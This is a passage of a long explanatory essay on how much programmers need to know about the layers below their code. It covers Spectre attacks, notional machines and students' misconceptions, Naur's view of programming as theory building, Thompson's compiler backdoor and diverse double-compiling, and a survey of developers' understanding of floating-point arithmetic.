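- In August, MIT researchers described one that uses a split-second gap in the chips' own defences, Gordon (2026), in *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*, reported. It opens between the moment the processor cleans up its prediction records and the moment it uses them. Bada (2026), in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*, wrote that the attack read a Linux password file in 18 minutes, and that AMD issued a fix while Intel chose to pay a bounty.
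- Chips with the newer RISC-V instruction set turned out to be vulnerable as well. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) covers three models that are open to all the major variants. Existing software defences don't carry over to them directly.
- In September, the research group VUSec disclosed an attack on the compilers that browsers use to translate code while it runs. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, lists language runtimes and the operating system's kernel among the other targets.

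AMD and Intel now provide part of the contract that Kocher's team wanted by publishing lists of instructions whose timing doesn't depend on the data. The *dfence* proposal goes further by having hardware makers state which operations can reveal their inputs through timing, and programmers use a new instruction to mark the values to protect. This slowed cryptographic code on a prototype processor by less than 1% on average. Davoli and colleagues still exclude attacks that measure power use, exploit changes in clock speed or rely on certain kinds of automatic fetching.

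### Specialists and the layers further down

Most programmers never write a fence, and specialists handle many of these problems for them. This can work well for arrays. Programmers who multiply large tables usually call a library that already orders the work to suit the cache. Tools can also reorder loops automatically and check that the answer stays the same. *Enhancing the Power of Polyhedral-Based Optimizations with Coordinate-Based Hill Climbing* (2026) gives an example where working in small blocks cuts the time to multiply 1,024 by 1,024 tables from over 2 seconds to about 0.1. Hardware might take over some of the work too. *Programmable Data Layouts via On-The-Fly Data Transformation* (2026) proposes rearranging data on the fly, so that a column of 16 numbers fills one cache line instead of touching 16.

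But specialists can't help a programmer who doesn't suspect that a loop could run 19 times faster, because that programmer won't call the library or ask for help. This is the best argument for some general knowledge of the machine, though programmers would need only enough to recognise a problem, not to solve it.

Security is different, because recognising the problem is specialist work, and even specialists sometimes fail. *SpecIBT* (2026) notes that Spectre attacks still sometimes succeed against the Linux kernel after many developers spent years defending it, and that teams with fewer resources seem to do worse. This is not a reason for ordinary programmers to study branch prediction, since they would be unlikely to find what the kernel's developers missed. For someone writing a shop's website, the useful response to Spectre is to install updates promptly. People who write cryptographic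 code, browsers or operating systems need to know how Spectre works.

Spolsky's reasoning also has no obvious place to stop. If the layer below leaks, so does the one below that, and nobody could learn all of them before writing a first program. The slow columns come from beneath the instruction set, several layers down for a Python programmer. *SKYFALL*, an attack on AMD processors, recovers decrypted microcode, the internal instructions a chip uses to carry out some of its official ones. Another attack, Rowhammer, changes bits in memory by reading nearby cells so often that it disturbs the bits' electrical charge.

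In practice, people stop learning about lower layers when going further would take more effort than dealing with the leaks, and that point depends on their work. Even experts on a leak can stop well before the lowest layer. Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero, who discovered Spectre independently, warned his audience in *Exploiting Branch Target Injection*, "I don't really understand how CPUs work", and said that much of the talk was based on guesses. He had worked out how the branch predictor behaved by experimenting on it. A programmer needs to know much less to put the array's loops in the right order. It is enough to know that neighbouring numbers arrive together and that C keeps each row together, without knowing how a cache is built.

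## The view that people need a model of an idealised machine

A programmer who knows that neighbouring numbers arrive from memory together is using a simplified picture of real memory. Benedict du Boulay, who taught programming in Edinburgh in the 1970s, thought that beginners also needed a simplified machine, but one based on the language they were learning, not on the hardware. *The black box inside the glass box*, which he published with O'Shea and Monk in 1981, called this a notional machine, "the idealized model of the computer" that the constructs of a language imply.

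On this view, programmers can ignore registers and caches, but they can't ignore the machine altogether, because knowing a language requires a model of an idealised one. A manual gives the rules one at a time, but to predict what a program will do, a person has to apply them in order and keep track of everything that changes. That is hard to do without picturing some kind of machine, and learners will make one up if their teacher doesn't supply one.

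The idea came out of teaching Logo, a language whose commands steer a drawing "turtle", to children and trainee primary school teachers. *Notional Machines in Computing Education* (Fincher, Jeuring and colleagues, 2020) gives a first-hand account, because du Boulay co-wrote it. The learners typed on noisy teletypes with no screen, and the mainframe that ran Logo was in the basement. To make up for this, a hand-drawn manual showed each command as a worker who heard input values through his ears, carried out actions with his hands and spoke the results.

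Du Boulay and colleagues set two conditions for a useful notional machine:

- **It must be simple.** It should have a few parts that interact in ways a beginner can easily understand, perhaps by analogy with something familiar. Describing what one instruction does should take only a few steps.
- **It must be visible.** Learners need some way to watch it work, because the text of a program doesn't show values changing. One teaching system of the time highlighted each command in a BASIC program as it ran.

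The Edinburgh group was trying to improve people's mathematics and never compared its method with another way of teaching programming. Some of the children and trainee teachers found Logo harder to learn than the group had expected.

### Two machines on one computer

Du Boulay's own example was that someone learning BASIC learns to work a BASIC machine, which is quite different from a Lisp machine. The same computer can run both of the following programs, which add the whole numbers from 1 to 4. The first is in an early form of BASIC:

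```
10 LET T = 0
20 LET I = 1
30 LET T = T + I
40 LET I = I + 1
50 IF I <= 4 THEN 30
60 PRINT T
```

The second is in Lisp:

```
(defun sum (n)
  (if (= n 0)
      0
      (+ n (sum (- n 1)))))
(print (sum 4))
```

A learner can follow the BASIC program by imagining a numbered list of lines, a marker on the current line, and two boxes labelled T and I. The marker moves down the list, and line 50 sends it back to line 30 until I reaches 5. By then T has held 0, 1, 3, 6 and finally 10.

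The Lisp program has no line numbers and never changes the value of a variable. To work out `(sum 4)`, the machine has to add 4 to the value of `(sum 3)`, which it doesn't have yet. It puts that addition aside and starts on `(sum 3)`, which needs `(sum 2)`, and so on down to `(sum 0)`, which is 0. Then it finishes the waiting additions in reverse order, getting 1, 3, 6 and 10. At the deepest point, five calls are in progress, each with its own `n`. The BASIC machine has only one box called N, so someone who pictures that machine can't explain how `n` can be 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 at once.

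Both programs use the same adding circuit, but knowing how it works wouldn't help anyone follow either of them. Krishnamurthi and Fisler (2019), in *Programming Paradigms and Beyond*, proposed using notional machines to organise the whole study of programming languages. Under their test of similarity, which Fincher and colleagues quote, two languages are alike to the extent that a notional machine for one correctly describes programs in the other.

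### A hidden mind in the computer

Juha Sorva, who studies programming education at Aalto University in Finland, reviewed decades of reports on beginners' misconceptions. He concluded that many of them, if not most, concern things that happen while a program runs but don't appear in its text. Shriram Krishnamurthi of Brown University has argued much the same from tests of more advanced students. If they are right, lessons about registers would not address the problem, because the mistaken beliefs are about variables, lists and functions, which are parts of the language.

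The claim is about misconceptions and doesn't cover every bug. Other researchers in the 1980s thought beginners understood individual statements well enough and mainly had trouble putting them together into a working program. Sorva accepted that this was a serious difficulty too, but thought people who misunderstand the statements will also combine them badly.

Some of the early evidence suggests that beginners don't picture a machine at all. Pea (1986), in *Language-independent conceptual "bugs" in novice programming*, described three kinds of error that turned up from primary school to college, whatever the language. Chandler (2014), in *Conceptual understandings of novice programmers*, gives short definitions of them. "Parallelism" is the belief that different lines of a program can be active at the same time. This Python program prints nothing:

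```
x = 5
if x > 10:
    print("big")
x = 20
```

Python checks the condition only once, when `x` is 5. A beginner who thinks Python keeps checking it will expect the program to print "big" when `x` becomes 20.

"Intentionality" is the belief that a program has foresight, so an early line can take account of what a later one will do. "Egocentrism" is the belief that the code contains more of the programmer's meaning than it does. For instance, a student might write a program to calculate an average and be puzzled that it never displays the result.

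Pea traced all three to a "superbug", the assumption that a hidden mind somewhere in the language can work out what the programmer wants. He supported this with examples of students' errors, which show that the beliefs exist but not how common they are. The superbug is the only misconception here that looking at the hardware might cure, because it is hard to believe in a hidden mind after following 7 + 1 through four full adders. The student would still have to learn what the language actually does.

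### Testing the core that many languages share

Python, JavaScript, Java, C#, Ruby and the Lisp family have very different syntax, but their notional machines have a lot in common. Lu and Krishnamurthi (2024), in *Identifying and Correcting Programming Language Behavior Misconceptions*, call the common part the Standard Model of Languages. In all these languages, statements run one after another, and the machine evaluates each expression when it reaches it rather than waiting until the result is needed. Programs can change both variables and the contents of lists. A variable's place in the program text determines which parts of the program can use it. Functions can use variables from the code around them, and the language frees memory automatically.

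These rules can combine in surprising ways. The following program is a shortened version of an example in which a programmer sets up the buttons of a calculator:

```
buttons = []
for i in range(3):
    buttons.append(lambda: print(i))
for b in buttons:
    b()
```

The first loop makes three small functions, with `i` equal to 0, 1 and 2, and the second loop runs them. Python prints 2 three times, though many people expect 0, 1, 2. Each function refers to the variable `i` itself, so it uses the value `i` has when the function runs, which is 2. Professional programmers make this mistake too, often enough that the designers of C# and Go changed how their loops work.

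Lu and Krishnamurthi had students write short "interesting" programs, then predict the output of one another's programs and explain their reasoning. They did this rather than rely on their own guesses about what confuses people, because experts often fail to imagine how a learner could go wrong. After two years, they picked out the programs that exposed a definite mistaken belief and turned them into three quizzes with 37 questions. They later expanded these into an online tutor with 89 questions.

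The students were taking an optional course on programming languages at a selective private university in the United States. Between 70 and 75 took it each year. Nearly all were studying computer science, most were in their third or fourth year, and all had programmed for at least a semester. They still made a lot of mistakes on programs of a few lines. In the quizzes, 29% thought that a variable created inside a function would be available outside it afterwards. When a function set its own parameter `x` to 0, 31% thought this would also change a separate variable called `x` outside the function.

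To match each wrong answer to a belief, Lu and Krishnamurthi wrote "misinterpreters", which are interpreters with one deliberate error. For example, one copies a list whenever a program gives it a second name. If a student's answer matches the output of only that misinterpreter, the student probably believes that a second name makes a copy. The researchers found explanations they had missed this way. They had attributed the 31% to a belief that functions can change the variables passed to them, but those students may have thought that the whole program had only one `x`.

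These are the rates for some of the questions in the tutor:

| Mistaken belief | Students whose answer matched it |
|---|---|
| Giving a list a second name copies the list | 67% |
| A calculation can wait until a later line supplies the values it needs | 57% |
| A list built from a variable changes when the variable does | 24% |
| A function can't use variables from outside it | 23% |
| Setting one variable equal to another links the two from then on | 12% |
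| A function keeps the value an outside variable had when the program created the function | 10% |
| Passing a list to a function copies the list | 10% |

Lu and Krishnamurthi guessed the second belief from students' answers and haven't yet checked it against the students' own explanations. The table also isn't a reliable ranking. Each figure comes from a single question, and the tutor corrected students as they worked, so some of the lower rates may reflect what they had just learned.

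Some of the errors may have come from students correctly applying the rules of a different language. The questions used a Lisp-like notation in which a program can't define the same variable twice, but 59% of students thought it could and gave the answer that similar code would produce in Python. This fits du Boulay's point that each language has its own machine, but it also means that some of the error rates might be lower in a language the students knew better.

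### Two names for one list

The belief at the top of the table concerns aliasing, which happens when two names refer to the same thing. Here is the question in Python:

```
x = [100]
y = x
x[0] = 200
print(y)
```

Python prints `[200]`. In the tutor, 30% of students got this right and 67% chose `[100]`. Following the program one line at a time shows why `y` changes although no line after the second mentions it until the end:

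| After this line | `x` refers to | `y` refers to |
|---|---|---|
| `x = [100]` | list A, which holds 100 | nothing yet |
| `y = x` | list A, which holds 100 | list A, which holds 100 |
| `x[0] = 200` | list A, which holds 200 | list A, which holds 200 |

The program creates only one list. The second line gives it another name, and the third changes its contents, so the change is visible through both names. If the third line were `x = [200]`, Python would create a new list and make `x` refer to it, and `y` would still be `[100]`. A learner therefore has to distinguish changing a list from making a name refer to a different list.

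Teachers often describe a variable as a box with a value in it. Lu and Krishnamurthi think this may do more harm than good. If `x` and `y` are two closed boxes, changing the contents of one can't affect the other, which is the answer most students gave. Picturing the names as two labels tied to one list works better.

A processor's manual wouldn't answer the question. In Swift, Apple's language for writing apps, the equivalent program prints `[100]`, because assigning an array to a second variable gives that variable its own copy. Swift and Python run on the same processors, so the difference comes entirely from the rules of the two languages. Some idea of memory does help, though. The tutor teaches a simplified notion of memory addresses so that students can picture two names leading to one place. Lu and Krishnamurthi didn't teach a comparison group about hardware, so their study can't rule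 out that such lessons would help.

Language designers could avoid the problem by making languages work as people expect. Copying every list would get rid of aliasing, but Lu and Krishnamurthi point out that this takes a lot of time and memory, which is presumably why these languages don't do it. Expectations also vary. When researchers asked a crowd of people how a language should behave, people disagreed with each other and individuals contradicted themselves.

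That inconsistency is a problem for the idea that a person has a single mental model. In the quizzes, 21% of students thought that a function created with `lambda` kept the old value of an outside variable, but only 10% thought so for a function created with an ordinary definition. The rule is the same in both cases. Some students may have no general model of functions, only separate expectations for each way of writing one.

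### How far the tutor corrected them

When a student chooses a wrong answer, the tutor displays an explanation of why the belief behind it is mistaken. The student then gets a similar program with different names and numbers, and has to type the answer rather than pick it from a list. The median time for one module was about ten minutes.

Lu and Krishnamurthi had enough questions on 11 misconceptions to track whether students made each mistake less often over time. Nine became less common, and for seven of them the drop was statistically significant. The other two became significantly more common. One was the belief that functions can't be used as values the way numbers can, which the tutor didn't address directly. The second was the belief that assigning a value to a nonexistent variable creates it, as it does in Python.

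This is only weak evidence that the tutor works. Every student got the questions in the same order, so later questions may have been easier, and there was no comparison group. Only 40 of the 71 available questions pointed to a single misconception. The researchers concluded that the tutor probably did no harm and may have done some good.

They also tried it on a class of 12 at a large public university in the United States with many Hispanic students, and on readers of an online textbook, who probably included some professional programmers. Of the 597 readers who started the first module, 103 reached the last. Questions that were hard for the original students tended to be hard for both of these groups, so the difficulties aren't limited to one university. But the comparison covers only how often people answered correctly, and the groups may have given different wrong answers.

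The results improved somewhat in later work. Lu's 2025 dissertation, *Identifying and Correcting Programming Language Behavior Misconceptions*, which has the same title as the earlier paper, describes a version of the tutor that lets students choose a more familiar notation, such as Python's or JavaScript's. Students became clearly more likely to answer correctly in five of eight tutorials, and every clear trend in answers that matched a misconception was downwards. Lu also built the Stacker, which displays a program's variables and lists at each step and so meets du Boulay's condition that learners should be able to see the machine work.

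In all of these tests, people predict what a program will do. Programmers also have to write programs, and a better notional machine may not help much with that. *Notional Machines and Programming Language Semantics in Education* (Guzdial, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2019) reports on a seminar where one group saw signs that knowledge of the machine doesn't immediately help people write code. The group thought students might have to connect that knowledge with what they know about planning a program.

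Much less is known about working programmers. Heinonen, Lehtelä and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts*, reviewed 187 studies published between 1977 and 2020. They found that research on the subject had declined and that many studies didn't build on earlier results. They called for studies of programmers who use modern tools.

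### What the idealised machine leaves out

The notional machine for C can't explain why going down the columns of a table is slower than going along the rows. It can't explain Spectre either, because a machine that finishes one statement before starting the next never does work that it later discards.

People who hold this view accept that these models are not entirely true. At the 2019 seminar, one group called notional machines "half truths" and compared them to models in physics, which are useful only within certain bounds. Another group gradually started using "notional machine" to mean "lie", and decided to find out how much teachers were willing to lie to their students.

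They answer that a teacher can add to the machine when a task calls for it. Guzdial and colleagues describe a group that built such a machine for Python in stages. The group started with a program containing a single assignment, which needed three rules, for variables, values and assignment. It then added three language features, one at a time, and looked for the smallest addition to the rules that would explain each. Andreas Mühling of Kiel University presented a similar series for everyday devices, in which each new level begins with something the previous one can't explain.

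A teacher could handle the slow columns in the same way, by adding a rule that data arrives from memory in blocks. But du Boulay's definition requires the machine to follow from the language alone, and this rule comes from the hardware. In practice, teachers have already loosened the definition. Kansas State University's *Notional Machines*, a chapter in an online textbook, describes the machine as a combination of hardware and language features, and says students need to know just enough about both to understand the programs they are writing. This is close to the view that programmers should know something about the layer below.

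Adding rules when they become necessary also works better for wrong answers than for slow programs. A student who expects `[100]` and sees `[200]` knows at once that their model is missing something, but gets no such sign from a slow loop that produces the correct table.

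## The view that no one can know the whole system

A programmer working on a four-line program can add a rule to their mental model after every surprise. But a large website may run on hundreds of servers with software from many suppliers, and its programmers keep changing it. Some people who run such systems think nobody could ever learn enough to predict what the whole system will do. They think safety has to come from dividing the knowledge among many people, testing the parts together, and recovering quickly when something breaks.

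SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, usually known as the STELLA report, argues that no one at an internet company can know its whole system. It came out of a workshop in New York in March 2017, where about 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University compared faults that had threatened their systems. The title refers to a snowstorm that stranded many of them for an extra night.

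### Seeing a system through a screen

SNAFUcatchers draw a line across their picture of a system. All the software and hardware are below it, and the people who build, watch and repair them are above it. The line consists of screens, keyboards and other interfaces. Nobody can see or touch anything below the line directly. An engineer types a command, reads the text that comes back, and uses a mental model to work out what must be happening. Each engineer has a different model, and it goes out of date as colleagues change the system.

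A beginner who runs 7 + 1 in Python sees only a screen, but can learn the few rules that produce the 8. David Woods, an Ohio State researcher who studies how people manage complicated machinery, claims that as a system becomes more complex, the accuracy of any one person's model of it "decreases rapidly".

The report calls this Woods' theorem but gives no proof. The claim is plausible because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of components. Ten components form 45 pairs that could affect each other, and 100 form 4,950. An engineer who had learned 45 pairs would know every pair in the small system but under 1% of those in the large one. This assumes that any component can affect any other, which Parnas designed his modules to prevent. Where contracts hold, an engineer can ignore most of the pairs, so Woods' claim is strongest where components affect each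 other in ways that no contract covers.

One of the workshop's incidents was of this kind. A normally reliable group of servers was very slow to start, and on the main one even a command to list some files took minutes. The engineers found nothing unusual on that server or the others, and the network seemed fine. They switched to a backup, which worked at first and then slowed down too. They were preparing for a major outage when they traced the problem to Logstash, a program further along the network that collected log messages, in which software records what it does.

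Logstash had begun accepting messages only occasionally. The main server's unsent messages filled the memory set aside for them, so its logging system kept stalling. This would not normally have done much harm, but the company had also installed snoopy, a program that recorded every command an operator typed, partly to help people reconstruct incidents afterwards. While logging was stalled, each command hung until snoopy stopped trying to write it to the log. When the engineers stopped Logstash, the main server finished starting.

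So a tool meant to show what the system was doing had made it almost impossible to inspect. The engineers needed to know which program was waiting for which, and knowing more about processors wouldn't have helped them.

The other incidents also came from unexpected interactions between components that had been vulnerable for weeks or months. The engineers recovered by forming guesses quickly, testing them with basic commands and dropping the wrong ones. In one case, a faulty update was spreading across several hundred web servers, and the site stayed up by luck, because the updating program was broken on a few of them.

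The workshop shows that experts can be badly wrong about systems they work on every day. It can't show that accuracy falls as complexity grows, because the companies chose which incidents to present and nobody measured how accurate the engineers' mental models were.

### What the builders know

Dividing up a system assumes that somebody understands each part. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that this understanding can never be fully written down. He saw the main product of programming as a "theory" in the programmers' heads, and the program text as secondary. Programmers who have the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world outside and why it is written as it is. They can also see how best to change the program when the world changes.

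In one of his examples, group A had written a good compiler, and group B wanted to extend it for a slightly larger language and a different computer. Group B had the full annotated source code, long written discussions of the design, and group A's advice. Even so, several of its major proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and instead added patches that would have ruined the design. Group A's members spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

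Naur also described a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it since the design stage. They relied on what they already knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help. Customers' programmers had documentation and training, yet regularly got stuck on problems that the first group solved easily.

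He concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. This becomes apparent only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He called re-establishing the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible", and thought a new team would usually do better to write a new program.

Two cases can't support a claim that strong, and Naur softened it by adding that revival is costly and may produce a different theory from the original. The weaker version is more believable, because programmers do take over code whose authors have left, and they can learn about it by running and changing it as well as reading it. But a company that relies on divided knowledge has to keep some of the people as well as the files, or it builds up what some now call cognitive debt.

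### Feeling that one understands

People who divide up knowledge also need to know where their own knowledge ends. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested this in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), with experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. Then they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked, and rated themselves again. They did so once more after answering a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and again after reading an expert's explanation.

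People rated their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) cites an estimate of this drop from two of the original experiments, 0.49 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move someone from the middle of the first ratings to about the 31st percentile. The drop was much smaller for facts and film plots, and small or absent for procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence can't explain all of it.

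Later studies have found the same illusion many times. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. Expertise may not remove it, since Gaviria and Corredor describe work in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own training, such as thermodynamics or object-oriented programming, but not everyday ones such as Wi-Fi.

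Part of the drop may come from people misunderstanding the question. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, repeated the experiment with 83 students, who had to explain a zipper and a hand-operated air pump. Some gave their first rating under the original instructions, and others were told to rate how well they understood the physical workings. The more specific instructions reduced the illusion for the zipper and removed it for the pump. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives an example of the ambiguity: a person who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how radio waves carry the music.

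On this account, people first rate how well they know what a device does, and then discover that the experiment is about how it works. Programmers can easily confuse the two as well. Someone who knows exactly what `c = a + b` does may feel that they know how the computer does it, and nothing will correct them until some hidden detail affects what their program does. Experiments with zippers are only indirect evidence about programmers, but surveys have found that programmers are also overconfident about floating point.

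### When the source code is clean

A programmer who understands every line of a program's source code may still be wrong about what the machine runs. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. C compilers are usually written in C, so making a new one requires an existing one. Thompson altered a compiler so that when it recognised the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a password he had chosen.

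Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations into the result. He compiled this version once and then deleted both alterations from the source. The source of the login program and the compiler was now clean, but compiling the clean compiler source with the altered compiler still produced an altered compiler.

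Reading a program's source code can't establish trust in the program if the compiler is untrusted. Thompson pointed out that an assembler or a processor's microcode could hide malicious code in the same way. A proof like CompCert's doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still has to compile the proven compiler.

David A. Wheeler worked out a reply in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). It checks a suspect compiler, A, with an independent one, B:

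1. Compile A's source code with B. This produces a new compiler that should behave as A's source says, although its machine code will look different because B chooses different instructions.
2. Compile A's source code again, this time with the new compiler.
3. Compare the resulting file, bit by bit, with the one A produces when it compiles its own source.

Two compilers that both follow A's source should choose the same instructions, so the files should be identical. If A contains Thompson's alterations and B doesn't, the files will differ. The check works only if A always produces the same output from the same input. B can be slow, and can even contain a trap of its own, as long as it doesn't affect how B compiles A's source. Wheeler later applied the method to GCC and used it to detect a Lisp compiler that another researcher, Wolfgang Goerigk, had deliberately corrupted.

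A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source code, but somebody still has to read the source to see whether the code is harmless. Whoever makes the comparison doesn't have to understand either compiler. To defeat the check, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers, which is much harder if unconnected people wrote them.

### The gap between two specialists

Specialists who each know their own part of a system well can still miss a fault that lies between those parts. At one of the workshop's companies, hundreds of teams depended on a service that built and tested their programs. When it stalled, the engineers came to suspect a message queue that an outside supplier hosted. The supplier's console showed the queue as healthy, and the supplier assured them it was. They moved to a new copy of the queue anyway, and the service recovered. The supplier gave them no information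 to help explain the failure.

People may also fail to notice such gaps. *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* reports four experiments in which people rated their understanding of unfamiliar natural phenomena higher when told that scientists understood the phenomena, even though the participants had received no explanation. The effect disappeared when the scientists were keeping the explanation secret. If the same thing happens at work, two teams could each feel they understand the boundary between them because each assumes the other does. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that easy access to search engines and AI will make such illusions worse.

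Defenders of divided knowledge can reply that each boundary between parts needs someone responsible for it, and that testing the whole system can expose a fault there even if nobody understands both sides. When tests miss a fault and it causes an incident, the specialists meet afterward for a postmortem. At the workshop's companies these meetings lasted about an hour and involved from about 5 to over 50 people, who often discovered that the system didn't work as they had thought. But few people look up old postmortems, and more of what was learned is lost each time it is passed to another department or company. Chips, compilers and operating systems often come from different companies, so postmortems are least effective where a gap in understanding could affect the most people.

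The Spectre vulnerability was in such a gap. Chips and compilers both met their specifications, so testing a program's output would not have revealed the problem. Recovery wouldn't have helped much either, because restarting a server doesn't make stolen data private again. Divided knowledge therefore works better for keeping a website running than for protecting its data.

### Where the four views part

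People who hold any of the four views can agree that somebody has to understand each layer. They disagree about how much everyone else needs to know, partly because they expect different answers to these questions:

- Do programmers already have accurate models of what they use every day, such as computer arithmetic and memory? If they are often wrong without realising it, they won't know when to call a specialist.
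- Does learning how a machine works inside make people better at using or programming it, or would the time be better spent on the rules of the language?
- How much do arithmetic, compilers and chips change what a language model writes, when its users have no contract to check the answer against?
- Can people leave AI-written code unread, as most of them leave a compiler's output unread?
- Does knowing a system's mechanism tell anyone what the system can and can't do?

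## What programmers know about computer arithmetic

Arithmetic is a good test of whether programmers accurately understand what they use every day, because the rules are public and most questions have a single right answer. Programmers seem to do well with whole numbers, whose rules are less strange than those for numbers with a fractional part. In *Do you really code?* (2021), 47 of 50 programmers knew how multiplying two large numbers could give a negative result, compared with 21 of 100 non-programmers. But the researchers wrote that question to tell the two groups apart, so they wanted programmers to find it easy.

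### Binary numbers with a limited number of digits

Computers usually store such numbers in floating point, which *Exposing Floating Point* describes as scientific notation in base 2, with limits on the number of digits and the size of the exponent. For example, 6.5 is 110.1 in binary (4 + 2 + ½), which is the same as 1.101 × 2<sup>2</sup>. The common 64-bit format, called `double` in C and `float` in Python, divides its bits into three fields:

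- The sign takes 1 bit, which is 0 for positive numbers and 1 for negative ones.
- The exponent takes 11 bits. The computer adds 1,023 to it before storing it, to avoid negative values.
- The fraction takes 52 bits and holds the digits after the point. The digit before the point is nearly always 1, so the computer doesn't store it.

The value of an ordinary number is therefore

(−1)<sup>sign</sup> × 1.fraction × 2<sup>exponent</sup>

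Computers have to round some numbers because they store a limited number of digits. In binary, 0.1 is 0.000110011..., with 0011 repeating forever, much as ⅓ repeats in decimal. The computer stores the nearest number it can, which is about 0.10000000000000000555.

Because the exponent is limited, some results are too large to store. The largest number the 32-bit format can hold is about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> (*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, 2024), and the 64-bit format can hold numbers up to about 1.8 × 10<sup>308</sup>. A larger result becomes a special value, infinity. Dividing 1 by 0 also gives infinity. Dividing 0 by 0 has no sensible answer, so it gives NaN, short for "not a number". Nearly all arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN, and a NaN isn't equal to anything, even itself. These rules come from IEEE 754, a standard that nearly all processors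 follow.

### Why the order of addition matters

Because the computer rounds after every operation, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Python shows this with three short numbers:

```
print((0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3)
print(0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3))
```

The first line prints 0.6000000000000001 and the second prints 0.6. Here are the steps, to 20 decimal places:

| Step | Exact sum of the stored numbers | After rounding |
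|---|---|---|
| First line: 0.1 + 0.2 | 0.30000000000000001665 | 0.30000000000000004441 |
| First line: add 0.3 | 0.60000000000000003331 | 0.60000000000000008882 |
| Second line: 0.2 + 0.3 | 0.50000000000000000000 | 0.50000000000000000000 |
| Second line: add 0.1 | 0.60000000000000000555 | 0.59999999999999997780 |

On the first line, both sums fall exactly halfway between two numbers the format can store, and the tie-breaking rule rounds both up. On the second line, the stored 0.2 is slightly too big and the stored 0.3 is too small by the same amount, so the errors cancel. Neither total is exactly 0.6, because the format can't store that number. Python prints the second total as 0.6 because that is the shortest decimal that identifies the stored number.

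An error in the sixteenth digit seldom matters, but the order in which a program adds and subtracts can also change the whole answer. Near 10<sup>16</sup>, neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 10<sup>16</sup> has no effect. A program therefore calculates (10<sup>16</sup> + 1) − 10<sup>16</sup> as 0 but (10<sup>16</sup> − 10<sup>16</sup>) + 1 as 1.

Programs that split a long sum among many processor cores often add the parts in whatever order the cores finish, so the total can change from one run to the next. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that training a small neural network 1,000 times on one machine produced 1,000 different sets of weights. Each training run took 0.48 seconds with operations that always gave the same result and 0.18 seconds with faster operations that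 did not. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that the order of operations also contributes to variation in language models' output.

### A quiz for scientists who program

Lafage (2020) complained in *Revisiting "What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-point Arithmetic"* that many people who work with computers still treat floating-point arithmetic as esoteric. Dinda and Hetland (2018), in *Do Developers Understand IEEE Floating Point?*, had already tested how well developers understand it by giving an anonymous online quiz to 199 people, most of whom wrote software for science and engineering.

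To find participants for their survey, Dinda and Hetland emailed the heads of 21 departments at their own university, managers at four US national laboratories, and academics at other universities. They asked them to forward the survey to suitable people at PhD level and above. Of those who replied, 37% were PhD students, 25% were faculty and 12% were software engineers. About half had trained in computer science or computer engineering. In slides about the survey, Dinda and Hetland called the lack of a random sample their biggest caveat.

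Most of the 15 core questions showed a piece of C code with a claim about it, and participants could answer "true", "false" or "don't know". The questions avoided technical terms such as NaN, because the aim was to find out whether people would think of these cases on their own. This table summarises what each question asked:

| Question | Right answer | % right | % wrong | % "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
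| Does a + b always equal b + a, for ordinary numbers? | Yes | 53.3 | 27.6 | 18.6 |
| Does the grouping of additions never matter? | No, it can | 69.3 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Does a × (b + c) always equal a × b + a × c? | No | 81.9 | 6.0 | 10.6 |
| Does (a + b) − a always equal b? | No | 80.4 | 6.0 | 12.6 |
| Is a == a always true? | No | 16.6 | 76.9 | 5.5 |
| Can two zeros be unequal? | No | 58.8 | 28.1 | 11.6 |
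| Is a square never negative? | Yes, never | 47.2 | 35.2 | 16.6 |
| Does a result that is too large wrap round, as with integers? | No | 60.8 | 24.1 | 11.1 |
| Is 1.0/0.0 a NaN? | No, infinity | 11.6 | 76.4 | 11.1 |
| Is 0.0/0.0 a NaN? | Yes | 70.4 | 9.0 | 19.6 |
| Can a + 1.0 equal a? | Yes | 54.8 | 26.1 | 17.6 |
| Can a − 1.0 equal a? | Yes | 53.3 | 25.6 | 19.6 |
| Do numbers very near zero have fewer digits of precision? | Yes | 52.3 | 24.6 | 22.1 |
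| Can a result be less precise than the numbers it came from? | Yes | 73.4 | 9.0 | 16.6 |
| Does the program get a warning by default when a result is infinite or NaN? | No | 69.3 | 10.1 | 19.6 |

On average, participants got 8.5 right and 4.0 wrong, answered "don't know" to 2.3, and left the rest blank.

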